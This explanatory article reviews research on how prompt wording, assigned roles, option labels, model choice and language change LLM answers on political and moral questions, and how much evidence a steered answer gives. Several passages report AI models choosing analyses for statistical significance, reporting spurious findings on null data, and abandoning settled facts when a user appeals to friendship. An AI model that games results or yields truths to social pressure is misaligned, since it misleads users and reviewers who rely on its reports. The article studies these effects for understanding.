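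The researchers then reran the agent on 3,000 smaller samples of the restaurants. The agent chose each employment measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't. An AI reviewer still judged 98.5% of these analyses sound, because each choice was defensible on its own.

Questions that involve no data can also have several routes to an answer. Grok's two answers about the number of genders relied on different definitions of "gender."

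### Same prompt, different model

Two people can also send identical prompts and get opposite answers because they use different models. Törnberg and Schimmel scored models' answers to the Political Compass Test from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Baseline scores ran from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick. A prompt that moved every model 0.8 points to the right would leave DeepSeek-R1 on the left, at −0.43, but put Llama 4 Maverick on the right, at +0.38.

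On such broad scales, the starting points are still fairly close together. Sakhawat and colleagues audited 26 models and found that 96.3% of the placements fell in the libertarian left quarter of the map. Models differ in other ways on narrower subjects. *Large Language Models Reflect* (2024) compared how models described prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from different parts of the world made different moral assessments, and so did the same model in different languages.

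*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' Political Compass scores differed enough between English, Spanish and French to change which of two models looked further left, though the models generally stayed in the same broad region.

Models with nearly the same baseline may also react differently to the same words. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, GPT-4o started at −1.12 and GPT-5 at −1.07. A sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican moved GPT-4o to −0.50, still on the left, and GPT-5 to +0.47, on the right. GPT-5 may have treated the sentence more as a request to answer like a Republican, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

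The effect of wording can also depend on the role. Debevc and colleagues checked 48 combinations of model and role and found that a change to the prompt made the answers fit the role better in 18, worse in 15 and made no clear difference in the other 15. Chance alone would produce only two or three clear differences. Playing a role requires agreeing with some statements and rejecting others, so wording that shifts all the answers in one direction can improve the fit for one role and worsen it for another.

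### Close calls

A model's choice between two answers is sometimes so close that changing their labels can change the choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this with dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each, the car must kill one of two groups, such as three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. An earlier study had asked models to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2" and inferred their moral preferences from the replies. Oh and Demberg kept the dilemmas and changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)".

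| Model | Choices that changed with the new labels | Same choice under all 16 versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 12.6% |

With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. When the prompt also included the line "Never ever start your response with 'I'", which was meant to prevent refusals, 97% of its valid choices differed from the original ones. Random guessing would have changed only about half, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing a label rather than a group of people.

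Its apparent moral preferences in the earlier study came partly from the same habit. In three-quarters of the dilemmas that set pets against people, sparing the pets was "Case 1". A model that favoured "Case 1" therefore seemed to value pets above people.

The last column of the table is a strict test. A model that independently changed 13% of its choices with each of the 15 rewordings would give the same choice every time in only 12% of dilemmas (0.87¹⁵). Some of the changes were also random, because the researchers set the temperature at 0.6. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

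The way a model picks its next token helps explain why a small change to the prompt can reverse its answer on a close call. Suppose "spare the pedestrians" scores 0.1 higher than "spare the passengers", which gives it a 52% chance under the softmax formula. If a change of label lowers its score by 0.4, that chance drops to 43%, and "spare the passengers" becomes the more likely answer. On a question where the right answer leads by 4 points, the same change lowers its chance only from 98% to 97%. This account fits Oh and Demberg's results, in which the models were much more reliable when one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

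van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on more capable models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is within the range of ordinary random variation, because the models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts even when the prompt stayed the same. Retelling the conflict from another point of view altered 24.3%, although two reviewers who checked a sample of the rewritten stories found the conflict itself unchanged.

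The task format mattered most. The researchers varied, for instance, whether the model explained itself before or after giving its verdict, and whether it chose from a list of verdicts. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same in all three formats. Agreement is probably higher in general, because the sample included an unusually large share of cases in which nobody was clearly at fault, and verdicts on those cases are the least stable. A second model also had to sort the free-text answers into categories, which adds errors.

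A list of two options can also exclude the answer a model would otherwise give. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-option dilemmas. Some commercial models chose the compromise about half the time or more. If such a model switches between the original two options when the labels change, it may not strongly prefer either.

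### What a yes is worth

Suppose a user wants to know whether a factual claim is true, such as that immigration lowers support for welfare, and a model says yes. The case against relying on a steered yes has two premises:

1. An answer is evidence for a claim only if the model is more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. A strong instruction to give an answer makes the model give it almost equally often in both cases.

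It follows that the steered answer is weak evidence for the claim.

The first premise applies to any kind of evidence. For example, a smoke alarm that rings all day is no reason to think there is a fire. The second premise, about how models behave, doesn't hold for every instruction because some models ignore an assigned belief, but it is much more plausible for direct orders. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked six models to write that a Swedish policy proposal was a bad idea, every model complied at least 97% of the time.

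Invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Let t be the share of true claims to which a model says yes, and f the share of false claims to which it says yes. For a user who starts out thinking that the claim is as likely to be true as false,

belief after a yes = t ÷ (t + f)

belief after a no = (1 − t) ÷ ((1 − t) + (1 − f))

| Prompt | Yes if the claim is true (t) | Yes if it is false (f) | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
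|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Pushes towards yes | 97% | 93% | 51% | 30% |

A yes to the neutral prompt should raise a user's belief from 50% to 73%. With the prompt that pushes towards yes, the same answer should raise it only from 50% to 51%, or from 90% to 90.4% for a user who was already 90% sure. A page of fluent agreement may still feel like strong confirmation.

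When the prompt pushes the model toward yes, a no is much more informative than a yes and lowers belief in the claim to 30%. But only 5% of answers are no, and with these numbers a no is slightly weaker evidence than a no to the neutral prompt. Its strength depends on how often the model answers no when the claim is true. If that happened for 1 in 1,000 true claims instead of 30, a no would lower belief to about 1%.

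Gunsilius and colleagues give a real example of an instruction changing how much evidence a result provides. They gave agents a list of 108 possible analyses of the immigration data and a rule for choosing among them. One rule required the agent to report a particular analysis whatever the result. Another required it to report that analysis if the result was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative.

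On the full data, both rules led to the same report, with the same p-value of 0.026, so a reader who saw only the report could not have told which rule the agent had followed. But under the second rule, the agent would have dropped this analysis if it had not been significant, so readers could only have seen it with a low p-value. After correcting for this, the researchers put the p-value under the second rule at 0.366, which is no real evidence of an effect. The p-value under the first rule stayed at 0.026.

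Most contested questions have no answer key, so nobody knows how often the model says yes to true claims (t) or to false ones (f). But a researcher can still limit how strong the evidence from a steered yes could be by testing claims together with their exact opposites. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so the overall share of yes answers is the average of t and f. If the model says yes 95% of the time, t can be at most 100%, so f must be at least 90%. A yes can then raise belief in a claim from 50% to at most 100 ÷ 190, or about 53%.

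This calculation applies only to factual claims, not to value questions such as whether immigration should be lower.

### Adding the mirrored prompt

A user who suspects that a prompt determined the answer can send its mirror image, which pushes towards no. Suppose the model is just as compliant in that direction, saying no to 97% of false claims and 93% of true ones. If its errors on the two prompts are independent, the results look like this:

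| Answers to the two prompts | How often this happens | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the push | 90% | 50% |
| Yes to both | 5% | 71% |
| No to both | 5% | 29% |
| Both go against the push | 0.2% | 50% |

The user usually gets opposite answers and learns nothing about the claim. But the user learns that the prompts determined the answers, which would not have been clear from a single confident yes.

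Even when the model says yes to both prompts, the user's belief rises only to 71%, slightly less than after one yes to the neutral prompt. The true figure would probably be even lower, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it under both prompts. So although mirrored prompts are good for detecting steering, they are a poor way to find out what is true.

### Can a steered answer still be useful?

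The quality of an argument doesn't depend on why someone made it. If a model told to oppose the minimum wage cites a sound study, the instruction doesn't make the study any weaker. But a capable model can usually find plausible arguments for either side, so finding some is not evidence that its side is right.

Checking the arguments also takes work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) links AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the number of checkable claims it makes. When the researchers limited the AI's output, it was no more persuasive than the humans. In the British experiments, GPT-4o made about 25 claims in a conversation of around nine minutes. Checking them all at three minutes each would take 75 minutes.

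A spot check is more realistic. If 62% of the claims are accurate, about nine in ten random samples of five will include at least one inaccurate claim. Finding one is enough reason not to rely on the rest, though it doesn't show which of the others are wrong.

Roles can also bring up considerations that a neutral answer leaves out. For example, a model in the role of a data scientist added a warning about treating sepsis in patients with brain injuries. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence about when this is most likely to help. When given a description of a person, Llama and Qwen models predicted that person's survey answers better on questions that divided people than on questions where most people agreed, but the reverse was true without a description.

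This suggests that roles are better for exploring a disagreement than for answering a settled question. However, the test measured how well the models predicted people's opinions, not whether those opinions were right. A consideration that comes from a role still needs to be investigated.

An answer that doesn't move when pushed deserves some extra weight, as the calculation for a no against the push shows, but a model's resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the most compelling result in the minimum-wage data, it declined, saying that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its choice of analysis did not depend detectably on statistical significance. Yet on invented data with no real effects, the same model reported a significant finding 74% of the time.

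Models can also give up settled facts without being given any evidence against them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed eight models from October 2025 and their eight successors from February 2026 to abandon five facts, including evolution and 2 + 2 = 4. In one conversation, a user established that they and the model were friends, argued that friends trust each other, and got the model to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

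Some of the newer models resisted for longer, but models gave way on each of the five facts in at least one conversation. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way even if it only suspended judgment, and their published examples don't show how often each tactic works. Their results still weaken the idea that a model holds an answer only as firmly as the evidence supports it.

A stable answer is not necessarily a good one either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that changed 14.3% of its verdicts on difficult moral scenarios when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Further training in moral argument cut this to 6.6%, which would look like a success if stability were the only test. But in a separate test that presented the same conflict from each side, the model still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before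 the training. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

### What each check can't show

Asking without a role is easy and removes the most obvious source of steering, but it doesn't make the answer neutral. The model still has its baseline lean and may adjust its answer to what it infers about the asker from the question. The same neutral question in Spanish might also get a different answer. If removing the role changes the answer, the user learns that the role mattered, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

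Mirrored prompts show whether the answer depends on the side named in the prompt. They can fail to reveal pressure that both prompts share, as when both think tanks asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding.

**Repeated runs** show how much an answer varies by chance. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on data science tasks and concluded that a single run is not a reliable way to judge a model. The tests ran from March to June 2025. Newer models may vary less, but only repeated runs would show this.

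Repeated runs can agree because one answer dominates, even if the model isn't matching each person to a particular answer. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as many different invented people, three times each. On interest in politics, pairs of runs for the same person agreed 92.1% of the time. But the model answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of the people, so even the answers for two randomly chosen people would agree at least 78% of the time (0.886²), which accounts for most of the agreement between runs.

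Repeated runs are also not independent evidence. If they were, five yes answers to the neutral prompt in the earlier example would raise belief from 50% to 99%. But a model that has learned a false claim can repeat it in all five runs, and then the last four answers add almost nothing to the first.

**Checking claims at the source** is the only one of these checks that brings in information from outside the model. A reader can find out whether a study exists and whether what it measured and the number it reports match the model's answer. This won't settle a question on which good studies disagree, and it can't reveal studies the model left out. To find omitted studies, the reader can ask the model for the best evidence on the other side and check those sources too, or look for a systematic review.
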